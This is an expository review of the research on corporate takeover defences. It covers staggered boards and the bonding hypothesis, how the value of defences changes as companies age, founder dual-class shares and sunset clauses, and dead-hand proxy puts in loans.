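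Some customers are powerful enough to get a contract that protects them if someone tries to take over a supplier. By 2011 Microsoft had the exclusive right to match any outside offer for 30 per cent or more of the shares of Nvidia, one of its chip suppliers. Most customers and suppliers have no such contract, so they have to judge how likely a takeover is.

### Evidence from initial public offerings

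Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2015), in *The bonding hypothesis of takeover defenses*, tested the theory on companies going public. They found that companies adopted more defences when they had important business relationships to protect, including those with major customers and suppliers. If managers adopted defences only for their own comfort, these relationships shouldn't make much difference. The relationships also lasted longer at companies with more defences. Among companies with important relationships, those with more defences had higher values and better operating performance after the offering.

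The effect on customers is the hardest result to explain without bonding. Cen and colleagues report that customers' share prices reacted more favourably to a supplier's offering if the supplier had adopted defences. The job security of the supplier's chief executive should matter to the customer's investors only if it affects the customer. Another explanation is that managers with secure jobs avoid bargaining hard with big customers, as the managers Bertrand and Mullainathan studied seem to have avoided conflict with workers. But then the supplier's own performance should have suffered, and Johnson and colleagues found that it was better.

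A company that expects to do well with a large customer might adopt more defences and then do well for reasons unrelated to them. The researchers therefore looked at which law firm handled each offering, because law firms differ in the defences they tend to write into charters. If companies do better when their lawyers happen to favour defences, the defences are more likely to be the cause. The method fails if the most promising companies choose particular law firms.

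Karpoff co-wrote both this study and the 2002 paper that blamed managers. The two explanations can hold for different companies. A company that sells standard goods to thousands of buyers has few relationships to protect, so its defences probably serve its managers. A young company that makes one component for one carmaker may need defences to win the order. Managers at both companies can claim to be protecting a relationship, so investors learn little from that claim.

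### Suppliers that depend on a few customers

Cen and colleagues looked for evidence of bonding in the effects of business combination laws, which companies mostly did not choose. They used data on 13,092 American companies from 1979 to 1995. Accounting rules required companies to disclose any customer that accounted for at least 10 per cent of their sales. The researchers compared how the laws affected operating profit, as a percentage of assets, at companies with and without a corporate customer that large.

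After a law passed, profitability fell by 1.5 percentage points at companies without a major customer, which fits the quiet-life explanation. At companies with one, the effect was 1.1 points more favourable, and the net change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers estimated that the benefit would outweigh the loss of discipline only if major customers accounted for more than 46.7 per cent of a company's sales. The median company with a major customer sold about a quarter of its output to such customers, so by this estimate the typical supplier did not benefit on balance.

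The details fit the theory well. The benefit was larger for makers of durable goods, which need servicing for years, and for companies that spent heavily on research and so probably made parts that were hard to replace. Protected suppliers won more major customers and kept them for longer. They also spent a smaller share of their revenue on selling and administration than other companies did.

One small sample covers pairs of suppliers in the same narrow industry that sold to the same customer, where only one supplier in each pair came under a new law. Relative to their industry, sales growth and profitability rose at the protected supplier and fell at its rival over the next three years. This is good evidence that customers care about takeover risk. It also suggests that protected suppliers gained partly by taking business from others, so the economy may benefit less than the protected companies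 do.

All of this depends on laws that Karpoff and Wittry consider a flawed natural experiment. Cen and colleagues avoid some of the problems by classifying each company by the state where it was incorporated when it entered the data, so a later move to a protective state does not distort the result. They also compare companies with and without major customers, so an error that affects both groups equally should cancel out. But the earlier takeover laws already covered many companies when the data began, and the estimates could be wrong if those laws affected small, specialised suppliers differently from other companies.

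### From benefit to cost as companies age

If defences protect relationships, they should be worth less once a company no longer depends on a few partners. In *The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses*, Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2021) studied 2,283 American companies without dual-class shares that went public between 1997 and 2011. They followed each company until 2014 or until it left the data. They collected the six provisions of the entrenchment index by hand from prospectuses, charters and later filings, which avoided the errors in commercial listings that had damaged earlier studies. On average, a company went public with 2.4 of the six provisions.

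The table shows how the link between takeover defences and Tobin's q changed as companies aged. The middle columns compare Tobin's q, minus the industry median, for companies that had few defences for their age and companies that had many. The last column comes from a separate regression for each age group, controlling for characteristics such as size, industry, year, and the shareholdings of the chief executive and institutions.

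| Years since going public | q above industry median, few defences | q above industry median, many defences | Difference in q per added defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.09 | 2.52 | +0.283 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.92 | +0.079 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.63 | +0.014 |
| 3–4 | 0.62 | 0.58 | +0.008 |
| 5–6 | 0.91 | 0.48 | −0.028 |
| 7–9 | 0.68 | 0.40 | −0.018 |
| 10 or more | 1.25 | 0.36 | −0.173 |

The association between takeover defences and company value turns from positive to negative about four or five years after the offering, or at about eight years when counted from the company's founding. Only the estimates for years 0 and 1 and for ten years or more are statistically significant, so the effect could be zero for most of a company's first decade. Each added defence was associated with $23.0 million more in company value at the offering and $41.5 million less at companies that had reached ten years.

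The supplier example shows how this could happen without any change to the charter. Suppose the supplier's special part saves the young manufacturer 4, and the manufacturer's protected managers waste only 1 because they still own many of the shares. The defence is worth 3 to the company. Ten years later the manufacturer buys standard parts from fifty suppliers, so reassuring any one of them saves it only 1. Its managers have sold most of their shares and now waste 4, so the defence costs the company 3.

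Johnson and colleagues looked for both changes in data on American listed companies from 1972 to 2018. If investors expect managers to spend money well, an extra dollar of cash should add about a dollar to a company's market value. It added $1.03 at companies that had gone public one to five years earlier, but only 75 cents at those that had been public for ten years or more. At the older companies, each dollar spent on buying businesses in unrelated industries was associated with a loss of 28 cents. An extra dollar of sales to large customers added 19 cents to the value of young companies and 8 cents to that of old ones, but the difference was only weakly significant.

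These figures measure how investors value cash and customers, so they are only indirect evidence about defences. The researchers then checked whether the same characteristics changed the link between defences and q. They found a more positive link at companies with valuable sales of durable goods and, less certainly, at those with valuable sales to large customers. Age still made a difference after they allowed for each of these characteristics, so the characteristics did not capture everything that changes as a company gets older.

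### Whether the defences cause the decline

This pattern might have arisen because weak companies disappeared, so the researchers repeated the test on the 544 companies that survived at least ten years. At the offering, each added defence was associated with a q that was 0.43 higher. After four years the association was close to zero, and after ten years each added defence was associated with a q that was 0.38 lower. The reversal was largest at companies that never changed their defences. These companies had held their defences since the offering, so low value at ten years can't have led them to adopt those defences.

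The estimated benefit falls by almost three quarters within a year, from 0.283 to 0.079. Few companies stop depending on their customers that quickly, so the first estimate may be too high. That estimate, for year 0, uses the first market price after the offering, and nearly 60 per cent of the companies went public during the technology boom, between 1997 and 2000. Johnson and colleagues found the same reversal among companies that went public before and after the boom, but enthusiastic pricing may still have inflated the early benefit.

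They also tried to isolate defences that had little to do with a company's prospects, again using law firms, as well as the habits of other companies that went public at the same time or in the same area. Both methods produced a reversal. But one implied that each added defence lowered the q of companies over four years old by about 12 points relative to younger ones. No company could lose that much, so that test adds little support.

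Johnson and colleagues concede that they can't completely rule out another cause that leads companies to adopt strong defences, gives them a high value at the offering, and later makes that value fade. They consider this unlikely, but inventiveness might be such a cause. In *How Does Private Firm Innovation Affect Anti-Takeover Provisions in Corporate Charters?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), finance scholars Chemmanur, Gupta and Simonyan report that companies with more or better innovations before their offering adopted more and stronger defences, and that inventive companies with strong defences received higher valuations. If an inventive company's advantage wears off as rivals catch up, its q will fall over the years even if its defences have no effect on it.

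Chemmanur and colleagues themselves think the defences help, because companies with stronger ones went on to produce more and better patents. Johnson and colleagues also reply that they found the reversal only at companies with at least two of the three provisions that shareholders and the board must both agree to remove, which include staggered boards. Fading inventiveness should have lowered value at other companies too. But Chemmanur and colleagues found that inventive companies were especially likely to have staggered boards, so the two explanations are still hard to separate. There is good evidence that the link between defences and value differs between younger and older companies. The claim that the defences cause the reversal is plausible but less secure.

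### Why earlier studies disagreed

The reversal helps to explain why studies of different companies had opposite results. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell found a negative link in listings that covered mostly older companies. The estimate for companies ten or more years past their offering is also negative. Studies of initial public offerings found a positive link, and the Massachusetts companies that gained from staggered boards were also unusually young. Researchers who mix young and old companies may find no average effect, even if defences matter to both.

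Age doesn't fully resolve the dispute. Cremers, Litov and Sepe found that value rose when companies already on the stock market adopted staggered boards, although the largest gains were at companies with the kinds of relationships that bonding would protect. A company's age is only a rough guide to those relationships, because a young retailer may never have had them and an old aircraft maker may still depend on customers who need spare parts for thirty years.

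### Why companies keep defences they no longer need

Companies almost never drop their defences as they mature, although doing so could avoid the later cost. In any given year, 98.7 per cent of the companies with defences kept all of them, and 93.3 per cent of the companies in the study never removed one. The average number of defences rose from 2.4 at the offering to 3.0 after ten years, mainly because companies added poison pills and golden parachutes.

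Managers have little reason to propose removing their own protection, so shareholders usually have to push for it, and each would rather leave the work to someone else. If a company worth $1 billion would rise in value by 1 per cent, or $10 million, without its staggered board, an investor with 0.5 per cent of the shares would gain $50,000 from its removal. That investor won't start a campaign that costs $200,000, even though shareholders together would gain fifty times that amount. Even a successful campaign may not be enough, because the board must also agree to change the charter.

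Johnson and colleagues found that companies were more likely to remove a defence when it appeared to do more harm and when shareholders could act together more easily. Removals were more common at companies in large cities and at companies with more stock analysts following them, more of their shares held by index funds, or a hedge fund that had bought a stake. Pressure from the Harvard project that campaigned against staggered boards had about four and a half times the effect of a typical difference in how useful the defences were. The project and the hedge funds may have picked companies whose defences were especially harmful, so these figures could overstate the importance of organisation. Still, they suggest that whether a company drops a defence depends heavily on whether somebody pushes for its removal.

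A takeover defence is useful at the start partly because it is hard to remove. A supplier that spends 10 on special equipment would get little reassurance from a staggered board that shareholders could abolish the following spring. A company that wants the early benefit therefore has to accept some risk of being stuck with the defence later, unless it can predict when its partners will stop needing the protection.

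Johnson and colleagues compare adopting defences to investing in a project whose costs come at the end, and leave open whether founders and investors take those costs into account at the offering. Founders and investors might reasonably give them little weight, because at least 43 per cent of the companies in the sample had been acquired or had left the stock exchange within five years, before the defences would on average have started to lower their value. The cost falls on the shareholders of the companies that remain listed, and by then the founders may have sold most of their shares.

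## Founder shares with extra votes, with and without an end date

A founder who keeps selling shares after a company goes public normally loses control eventually, because the buyers get votes with their shares. Dual-class shares prevent this by giving some shares more votes than others. The public usually buys shares with one vote each, while the founder and a few other insiders hold shares with ten. SpaceX used this structure in June 2026 for the largest initial public offering on record. Elon Musk holds about 42 per cent of the rights to its profits but more than 80 per cent of the votes (Adams and Ferreira, 2026, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*).

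### Control with a tenth of the shares

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 40 of them, with ten votes each, and the public holds 60, with one vote each. The founder has 400 of the 460 votes, or 87 per cent. Over the next few years the founder sells 30 shares, which become one-vote shares when sold. The founder now has 100 votes and the public 90, so the founder owns a tenth of the company but still has 53 per cent of the votes. If the founder then makes a decision that lowers the company's value, the founder bears 10 per cent of the loss and the other shareholders bear 90 per cent. The founder keeps a majority of the votes until their stake falls to one eleventh of the shares, or about 9 per cent.

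A challenger can overcome a staggered board by winning two annual elections, but nobody can outvote a founder who holds a majority of the votes. Since 1994 American exchanges have barred listed companies from reducing the votes of existing shareholders, so a founder who wants extra votes generally has to arrange them before the company goes public.

More founders now keep shares with extra votes when their companies go public. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 961 dual-class companies among 9,343 American offerings between 1980 and 2025, or 10.3 per cent. In 2025 alone, 37 of 90 companies had dual-class shares, or 41.1 per cent, the highest proportion of any year. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. The annual proportion is erratic because few companies now go public, and in 2024 it was only 16 of 72. Most of the jump in 2025 came from outside technology, where the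 proportion rose from 17.2 per cent in 2024 to 37.3 per cent.

Over a longer period, founders account for most of the growth in dual-class offerings. Adams and Ferreira report a finding by Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov that founder-controlled dual-class companies grew from 3 per cent of all offerings in 1994–2006 to 19 per cent in 2017–2019. Dual-class companies with other controllers, such as parent companies, became no more common. The four researchers attribute the change to bargaining power, since a founder who can easily raise money privately doesn't have to accept public investors' terms. After cloud computing reduced the capital that software companies needed, those companies became more likely to list under a founder's control. But *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), by the same researchers, also reports that founder control was more likely at younger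 companies with more valuable patents. It suggests that founders use control to commit the company to a long-term strategy.

### A plan that investors cannot judge

Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, explain why even a founder with no wish to exploit investors might insist on control. They use "idiosyncratic vision" to mean a business plan that the founder sincerely expects to beat the market but can't prove to outsiders will do so. The founder may have only experience and intuition to go on, or may need to keep the details from competitors. If the plan works, all shareholders gain in proportion to their stakes.

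If a founder has raised money but the product is a year late, investors can't tell a temporary setback from bad management, as in Stein's model. They therefore want the power to dismiss the founder or close the business. Goshen and Hamdani add that founders and investors may disagree even when they have the same information.

Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors shut down his first company after he insisted on perfecting the car before selling it. At his second company, investors replaced him with Henry Leland. Ford kept control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the most successful businesses in history. But Leland renamed the second company Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed, so its investors did well without Ford. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that the example shows how much founders value control, not that founders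 are always right.

Google's founders defended their extra votes in similar terms, telling shareholders that the first Android phone took more than three years to ship and that the operating system took another three to reach critical mass.

Goshen and Hamdani find that dual-class shares give founders a lot of freedom but create high agency costs, and they do not claim that the structure is the best compromise. A founder with a large stake in ordinary shares has similar freedom with lower agency costs, because a controller who owns 80 per cent of a company can take value only from the holders of the other 20 per cent. But few founders can afford a majority of a very large company, so some may offer investors dual-class shares or nothing.

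This argument supports the founder's freedom to act, including the freedom to change course. A founder with a majority of the votes can carry out a plan that investors dislike, but can also drop a promise that persuaded them to invest.

### Why the case for control weakens

In 2017 Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that dual-class shares may make sense when a company goes public but become less efficient as it ages. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste summarise and test this argument in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2022). The reasoning is that the founder's advantage fades as the company carries out the original plan and comes to need different skills. Meanwhile the founder sells shares to diversify, and so bears less of the cost of bad decisions. The founder then has little reason to give up control, even if that control has become harmful.

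Suppose the company in the earlier example is now worth 1,000 but would be worth 1,100 if every share had one vote. The founder values control at 20. A founder who still holds the original stake of 40 per cent would gain 40 by giving up the extra votes and should agree. A founder whose stake has fallen to 10 per cent would gain only 10 and will refuse, so the other shareholders miss out on a gain of 90.

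Few controllers give up their extra votes. Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, found that only 56 (15 per cent) of the 373 dual-class companies that went public between 1994 and 2015 had switched to a single class of shares. Cremers and colleagues found that about 20 per cent switched within a decade of going public, and that companies eventually became less likely to switch as they aged.

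Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer. They also describe a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, who compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Apart from departures caused by a sale or delisting, chief executives left at about the same rate in both groups, between 7 and 8 per cent a year. Buyers acquired 32 per cent of the single-class companies but 16 per cent of the dual-class ones. These results weaken the claim that founders use extra votes to stay on as chief executive. They are weaker evidence about whether founders keep control, since a founder can step down and still choose the board that appoints a successor.

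Some theorists argue that dual-class shares make it easier to transfer control. In the example, a buyer could take over by purchasing the founder's 10 shares instead of more than half the company, provided those shares kept their extra votes. With fewer shares to trade, the founder is less able to use private knowledge of the company's value to hold out for a higher price. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka studied 142 established companies that adopted dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. About half had been acquired by 2004, the same rate as among comparable single-class companies. But most already had a dominant shareholder before the change, so the sample is a poor guide to young companies led by founders.

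### The premium and when it disappears

Cremers and colleagues tested Bebchuk and Kastiel's prediction on American companies from 1980 to 2019. They matched dual-class companies with single-class ones of similar size and profitability in the same industry, which produced 563 pairs, according to Adams and Ferreira. At the end of the offering year, the average q was 3.20 for dual-class companies and 2.81 for single-class companies, a premium of 14 per cent. The premium shrank over about six years and then became a discount of about 0.2. For ordinary takeover defences, the reversal came after four or five years.

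The detailed findings fit both sides' reasoning. Only dual-class companies whose founder-managers were younger than 49 had an initial premium, which was about 0.7 in q. The later discount appeared mainly at companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their economic stake had widened. Over the first eight years, the average gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points, while insiders' average economic stake fell from 44 to 34 per cent.

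Kim and Michaely followed 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. They counted a company as young until it had been listed for 12 years, the median in their data. Young dual-class companies had a q 9 per cent higher than similar single-class ones, but their q then fell by 10 per cent more as they matured. This implies that mature dual-class companies had about the same q as similar single-class ones, or a slightly lower one. The 12-year mark is not an estimate of when the premium disappears, and cut-offs between 5 and 15 years gave similar results. Profit margins, labour productivity and innovation also declined more at dual-class companies.

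Investors' reactions followed the same pattern. The abnormal return was 3.5 per cent when young companies announced that they would adopt dual-class shares, and minus 1.2 per cent when mature companies did. When mature companies announced that they would return to one vote per share, the abnormal return was 4.4 per cent. The same announcement by young companies had no significant effect.

None of this shows that extra votes cause the early premium. A company that investors badly want to own can get both a high price and generous terms for its founder, and its value may later fall as enthusiasm fades. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Kim and Michaely partly address it by comparing companies that had similar q at the offering, and they still found a steeper decline at the dual-class ones. But companies with similar q may have differed in how long their advantages would last.

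Older data show no early premium. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter studied 2,622 offerings from 1990 to 1998 and found that dual-class companies traded at lower prices relative to earnings than single-class companies, both at the offering and in each of the next five years. Adams and Ferreira think the difference may reflect the kinds of company involved, since many dual-class companies in the 1990s were businesses that a parent company had partly sold off, and few were technology companies led by founders. They consider the overall evidence on value inconclusive.

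Ritter's figures on share returns also look favourable to dual-class technology companies. In the three years after their first day of trading, measured from that day's closing price, these companies returned 18.6 percentage points more than companies of similar size and book-to-market ratio. Single-class technology companies returned 2.4 points less than their equivalents. Outside technology, dual-class companies trailed similar companies by 12.1 points and single-class companies by 13.8. The technology result is an average of 309 companies, so a few very successful ones could account for much of it. It also covers only the first three years, when even Bebchuk and Kastiel would expect founder control to do the least harm.

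### Four ways to end the extra votes

A sunset is a term that ends an arrangement on a set date or after a specified event unless someone renews it. In Kim and Michaely's data, 66.2 per cent of dual-class companies had a sunset, but only 6.4 per cent had one based on the time since the offering. Most sunsets took effect only if insiders transferred their special shares or if their combined stake fell below a threshold.

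| Design | What triggers it | How the founder can avoid it | What is known of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | A set number of years after the offering | Only by getting the charter changed | Discounts appear on average after about seven years, but few companies have tried it |
| Minimum stake | The founder's or insiders' stake falls below a threshold | By keeping just enough shares | Limits the gap between votes and exposure, but seldom ends control |
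| Departure or death | The founder leaves the company or dies | By staying in office | No good estimate of its effect on value |
| Renewal vote | Other shareholders refuse to extend the extra votes | Only by winning their support | Untested; the case for it rests on the decline in value |

When the review site Yelp listed in 2012, it set its dual-class structure to end after seven years. Kim and Michaely consider such clauses effective because they don't depend on what the founder wants at the time. The clause still has to stop the founder from using a majority of the votes to postpone the date. A fixed date also treats every founder alike, although the average discount after seven years is weak evidence about any particular founder. And as the date approaches, a founder has less reason to start a project like Android, which might look like a failure when control ends.

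Evidence on forced ends to dual-class shares comes mainly from Belgium, whose parliament abolished them in 1934. Moortgat and colleagues, whose work Adams and Ferreira summarise, found that share prices fell slightly at companies that had used the structure since their foundation and rose at those that had adopted it later. This fits the idea that the structure suits young companies better. It also fits Kahan and Rock's emphasis on consent, because shareholders in the first group knew about the unequal votes when they bought. But the law affected all the companies at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other news.

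Kim and Michaely regard minimum-stake clauses as mostly ineffective, because the founder decides whether to sell. If the threshold in the earlier example were 15 per cent, the founder could sell down to 15 shares and keep control indefinitely. But the founder would then bear 15 per cent of any loss instead of 10, which partly answers the complaint about shrinking stakes. Goshen and Hamdani likewise want the law to keep tying a controller's freedom to a large investment. A later study by Gompers, Ishii and Metrick offers some evidence for this. At dual-class companies, it linked larger insider stakes to higher q more consistently than it linked greater voting power to lower q. However, a minimum stake does not protect the company from a founder whose judgement has declined.

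Clauses that end the extra votes when the founder transfers the special shares have another drawback. A buyer can no longer gain control by purchasing the founder's small block, so the company loses the easier transfer of control that some theorists see as an advantage of the structure.

Departure clauses, which end the extra votes when founders leave, fit the founder's-plan argument well, since an heir or outside manager has no claim to the founder's vision. Anthropic's founder share, for example, ends once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of Anthropic's seven founders in it for 90 days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Chief executives leave dual-class companies at rates that suggest such clauses could often take effect within a decade or so, but founders at those companies could usually resign without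 losing their votes. A tired founder who would lose the votes by resigning has a reason to stay. If the clause depends only on death, it may not take effect for forty years.

Under a renewal vote, the founder must persuade the shareholders who would benefit from ending the arrangement. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed such a vote after a set number of years, and Cremers and colleagues think their own evidence tends to support holding it in the seventh year. Kim and Michaely suggest repeating it every seven years. Unlike a fixed end date, a vote lets shareholders keep a founder who is still doing well. But it returns the decision to shareholders who, on Goshen and Hamdani's account, can't judge the founder's plan. Seven years of results will help them assess the original business, but not a project the founder began the year before.

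Supporters of sunsets can cite companies that ended their dual-class structures voluntarily. Lauterbach and Pajuste found that Tobin's q rose significantly on average at these companies, although some controllers seem to have used the enthusiasm to sell their own shares at inflated prices. Because the controllers at these companies had all agreed to the change, the gain might be larger or smaller where a sunset forces it.

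Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder-controlled companies are substantially less likely than other dual-class companies to adopt sunsets based on time or ownership. Investors have the best chance to insist on a sunset when a company goes public, but founders of the most sought-after companies are in the strongest position to refuse at that point.

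## Loan terms that penalise replacing the board

Founders have to secure their extra votes before the company goes public, but a board can protect itself later, without asking shareholders, by signing a contract that makes its own removal expensive. Shareholders can still vote the directors out, but the company remains bound by the contract. The best-studied contracts of this kind are loans and bonds.

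### The proxy put and its dead-hand form

Lenders first asked for such terms to protect themselves against buyouts. When the private equity firm KKR bought RJR Nabisco in 1988, it added to the company's debt, and the existing bonds lost 14.5 per cent of their value. Bondholders increasingly demanded the right to immediate repayment if control of a company changed, often called a poison put. The proportion of new corporate bonds with a poison put rose from 2.6 per cent in 1986 to 32.1 per cent in 1989, according to *Poison Bonds* (Renjie and Xia, 2023).

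The standard term penalises the company if an outsider acquires a controlling block of shares or if most of the board changes within a set period, typically 12 to 24 months according to JD Supra's *Are Proxy Puts Kaput*. The second trigger is known as a proxy put. Because directors also retire, it doesn't count new directors whom the sitting directors have approved. Approving someone only means accepting that they are fit to serve, so a board can approve its rivals, campaign against them and still spare the company the penalty if they win.

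Under a dead-hand proxy put, anyone who first joins the board through an actual or threatened proxy fight counts towards triggering the penalty, even if the sitting directors approve of them. Only the lender can waive it. The term matters most to activist hedge funds, which typically buy about a tenth of a company's shares and try to change its strategy by replacing directors. A bidder for the whole company usually arranges enough money to repay its debts, but an activist fund doesn't.

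### What the penalty does to a vote

Suppose a company owes $500 million at 5 per cent for another five years, and would have to pay 8 per cent to borrow the same amount now. An activist proposes new directors whose plan would add $40 million to the company's value. If they win and the lender demands repayment, the company will pay an extra $15 million a year in interest. Over five years, those extra payments have a present value of about $60 million. Shareholders would lose $20 million, so they should vote against the new directors even if they think the plan is good.

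If the lender instead waived the term for a fee of 0.5 per cent, or $2.5 million, shareholders would gain $37.5 million. They may have to vote without knowing what the lender will do, and on these figures they should support the activist only if they think a waiver is at least 35 per cent likely. A lender that could lend the money elsewhere at 8 per cent has good reason to refuse. If rates had fallen to 4 per cent, it would rather keep the old loan, so its threat to demand repayment would not be credible.

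Two disputes in Delaware show both situations. In 2009 the drug maker Amylin had $915 million of debt that could fall due if activists won a majority of its board, but only $817 million in cash. It warned shareholders that it might be unable to repay. After the activists and other shareholders sued, its bank lenders gave up the dead-hand term for a fee of 0.5 per cent. In 2013 the board of SandRidge Energy gave a similar warning about $4.3 billion of bonds with an ordinary proxy put. But the bonds were trading well above face value, so holders had little reason to ask for repayment, and the board later acknowledged there was no risk.

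### Protection for lenders or for managers

Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner asked in 1993 whether such terms in bonds protected bondholders or entrenched managers. Lenders have some reason to fear activists. One study cited in *Dead Hand Proxy Puts and Shareholder Value* (Griffith and Reisel, 2017) found that a company's bonds lost 3.9 per cent when an activist fund appeared and another 4.5 per cent over the rest of the year, after allowing for market movements. Another found that interest margins on loans rose when activists pushed for more borrowing or a merger, but fell when they replaced badly performing managers.

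A term that penalises replacing the board can protect the lender's loan or the chief executive's job. These two purposes conflict most when an activist only wants to dismiss a poor chief executive. A lender protecting its loan should then waive the term, because better management makes repayment more likely, but a chief executive using the term for protection would want the lender to refuse.

The court cases contain evidence of both motives. Amylin had tried to negotiate a milder term, but its banks insisted on the dead-hand wording. Shareholders of the health company Healthways voted in May 2012 to ask for an end to its staggered board, and eight days later the company added a dead-hand put to its loan agreement. The judge in the later lawsuit observed that lenders and directors both gain from entrenchment, while the shareholders who lose from it take no part in the negotiations.

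Early studies of bonds were also inconclusive. One found that companies that included a poison put in bonds issued in 1988 and 1989 paid about a quarter of a percentage point less in interest. Another study of those years found that when a company issued a bond with a poison put, its existing bonds rose in price and its shares fell. The fall in shares could mean that managers were protecting themselves, but shares would also fall if bondholders had gained at shareholders' expense.

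### Dead-hand terms in 53,000 loans

Griffith and Reisel searched company filings for dead-hand puts and combined the results with a database of commercial loans. Their sample covers 53,132 loans to 7,788 companies from 1994 to 2014. They found more than 2,700 dead-hand puts in loan agreements but fewer than 60 in bonds. The proportion of loans with the term rose from 0.24 per cent to more than 16 per cent, with a sharp increase after 2008. Activist campaigns also increased, from 27 in 2000 to 214 in 2013.

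Lenders charged less for loans with a dead-hand put. The average interest margin was 2.23 percentage points with one and 2.32 without. After adjusting for differences between the companies and loans, the researchers estimated a saving of up to half a percentage point. On a $500 million loan, the raw difference is worth about $455,000 a year and the largest adjusted estimate $2.5 million. The size of the saving depends heavily on the adjustment, but lenders appear to value the term either way.

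If dead-hand puts entrenched bad managers, companies with these terms should have gained value when courts restricted their use. Griffith and Reisel measured share returns over the three days from each of three Delaware rulings, in the Amylin, SandRidge and Healthways cases. After the Amylin ruling, returns at companies with and without a dead-hand put did not differ significantly. After the SandRidge ruling, the median company with one lost 0.4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for other companies, although average returns were almost the same.

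The Healthways ruling of October 2014 should have been the best test, because it allowed shareholders to sue directors merely for agreeing to a dead-hand put. The results were inconclusive. Average returns at companies with the term were slightly positive, but not significantly different from those at other companies.

Griffith and Reisel conclude that dead-hand puts do not harm shareholders and may sometimes help them. They argue that cheaper loans alone can't explain the results. Companies had already secured their interest rates, so a ruling that weakened the term should have let shareholders keep the saving without the term's drawbacks. They suggest that shareholders place little value on their votes until a proxy fight begins, or that lenders help by blocking activists who would load the company with debt and letting through those who would replace bad managers. They want courts to accept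 the term when a board agrees to it, but to check during a proxy fight whether the board sought a waiver and whether the lender had a good reason to refuse.

The evidence for a benefit to shareholders is thin and relies mostly on the SandRidge ruling, which concerned an ordinary proxy put. The court held that directors should normally approve qualified rivals, which weakened ordinary puts but left dead-hand puts in place. Companies with dead-hand terms may therefore have become better protected relative to the rest. If so, their lower median return would suggest that investors disliked the protection. The other two rulings give little sign of harm, but a small effect is still possible, especially since only about a fifth of the loans with the term went to companies that faced an activist during the sample period.

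### Moving a defence into an ordinary contract

Arlen and Talley (2003), in *Unregulable Defenses and the Perils of Shareholder Choice*, had predicted that managers would turn to contracts like these. Many scholars wanted shareholders to decide on takeover bids. Arlen and Talley replied that managers who lost their open defences would still want to avoid a takeover, and would look for protection they could build into ordinary business deals, such as leases, licences, joint ventures, employment contracts and loans. Arlen and Talley called these protections embedded defences.

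Embedded defences are hard to police because the same term can serve a sound business purpose in one contract and protect managers in another. A licence that ends if control changes may reassure a partner who fears having to work with a competitor, and the company may get a better price in return. A court would have to judge the whole deal to tell whether managers gave up too much for the term. Embedded defences can also cost shareholders more than a poison pill, which a board can cancel at will. Arlen and Talley therefore argued that giving shareholders the final say on takeover bids could leave them worse off, even if they judged every bid correctly.

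Investors' campaign against poison pills provided a test. In December 2004 ISS, which advises institutional investors, said it would recommend voting against directors who adopted or renewed a pill without shareholder approval. Renjie and Xia report that, among large companies with investment-grade credit ratings, the proportion with a pill fell from 59 per cent in 2004 to 17 per cent in 2010, while the proportion with at least one poison put bond outstanding rose from 7 to 63 per cent.

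The two trends could have had separate causes. Much of the change took place during the buyout boom of 2006 and 2007, which gave bondholders their own reason to ask for protection. But Renjie and Xia compared companies in the same industry and year and still found that those with a pill were less likely to issue a poison put bond. They also examined 506 votes on pills between 2005 and 2021. When a proposal against a pill narrowly passed, the company had a 12.5 per cent chance of issuing a poison put bond within a year, compared with zero when the proposal narrowly failed. Close votes are a good natural experiment because companies on either side of the line should be similar. However, the average company in the wider sample had a 21 per cent chance of issuing such a bond in any year, so the gap may be due more to an unusually low rate after narrow failures than to a rise after narrow passes.

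The interest rates on these bonds are better evidence of managers' motives. On average, companies paid 0.11 percentage points less interest on bonds with a poison put, as expected if the term is useful to bondholders. Companies that used the bonds to replace a poison pill paid 0.33 points more. These companies probably didn't include the term to save money, since they gave lenders extra protection and still paid a higher rate, though lenders may have considered them riskier for other reasons. Share prices also fell more when companies issued the bonds after removing a pill.

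Arlen and Talley were only partly right in the case of dead-hand puts. Outsiders could find and attack these terms. After the Healthways ruling, shareholders' lawyers sued or threatened many companies that had them, and new adoptions fell sharply in late 2014. But companies still adopted 151 dead-hand puts in 2015, 48 of them at companies incorporated in Delaware. Griffith and Reisel suspect that boards had learned to record careful deliberation in their minutes, which would satisfy a court without changing the contract. By June 2015 judges were also questioning how much companies gained from removing the terms when no proxy fight was in prospect (Bloomberg BNA, *Dead Hand Proxy Puts Face Continued Scrutiny*, 2015).

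Griffith and Reisel found no sign that companies used dead-hand puts to replace staggered boards, although the timing at Healthways was suspicious. Managers seem to have replaced some open defences with contracts, but the evidence does not support treating every such contract as a disguised defence.

### Contracts as a means of self-binding

Like a staggered board, a proxy put protects directors but not their policies. A company could instead bind itself by contract to a stated policy, agreeing that its debt would fall due if it abandoned that policy. The evidence from loans suggests when this might work.

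The company needs to make its commitment to a real counterparty. In 1998 Delaware courts rejected a dead-hand version of the poison pill, which newly elected directors could not have cancelled. Griffith and Reisel argue that a loan is different because the board binds its successors through a bargain with someone who gave something in return. The counterparty also has to care about the policy. A supplier that has bought special equipment will resist a change that makes the equipment useless, but a bank that expects to be repaid either way has little reason to enforce a promise meant mainly to protect the public.

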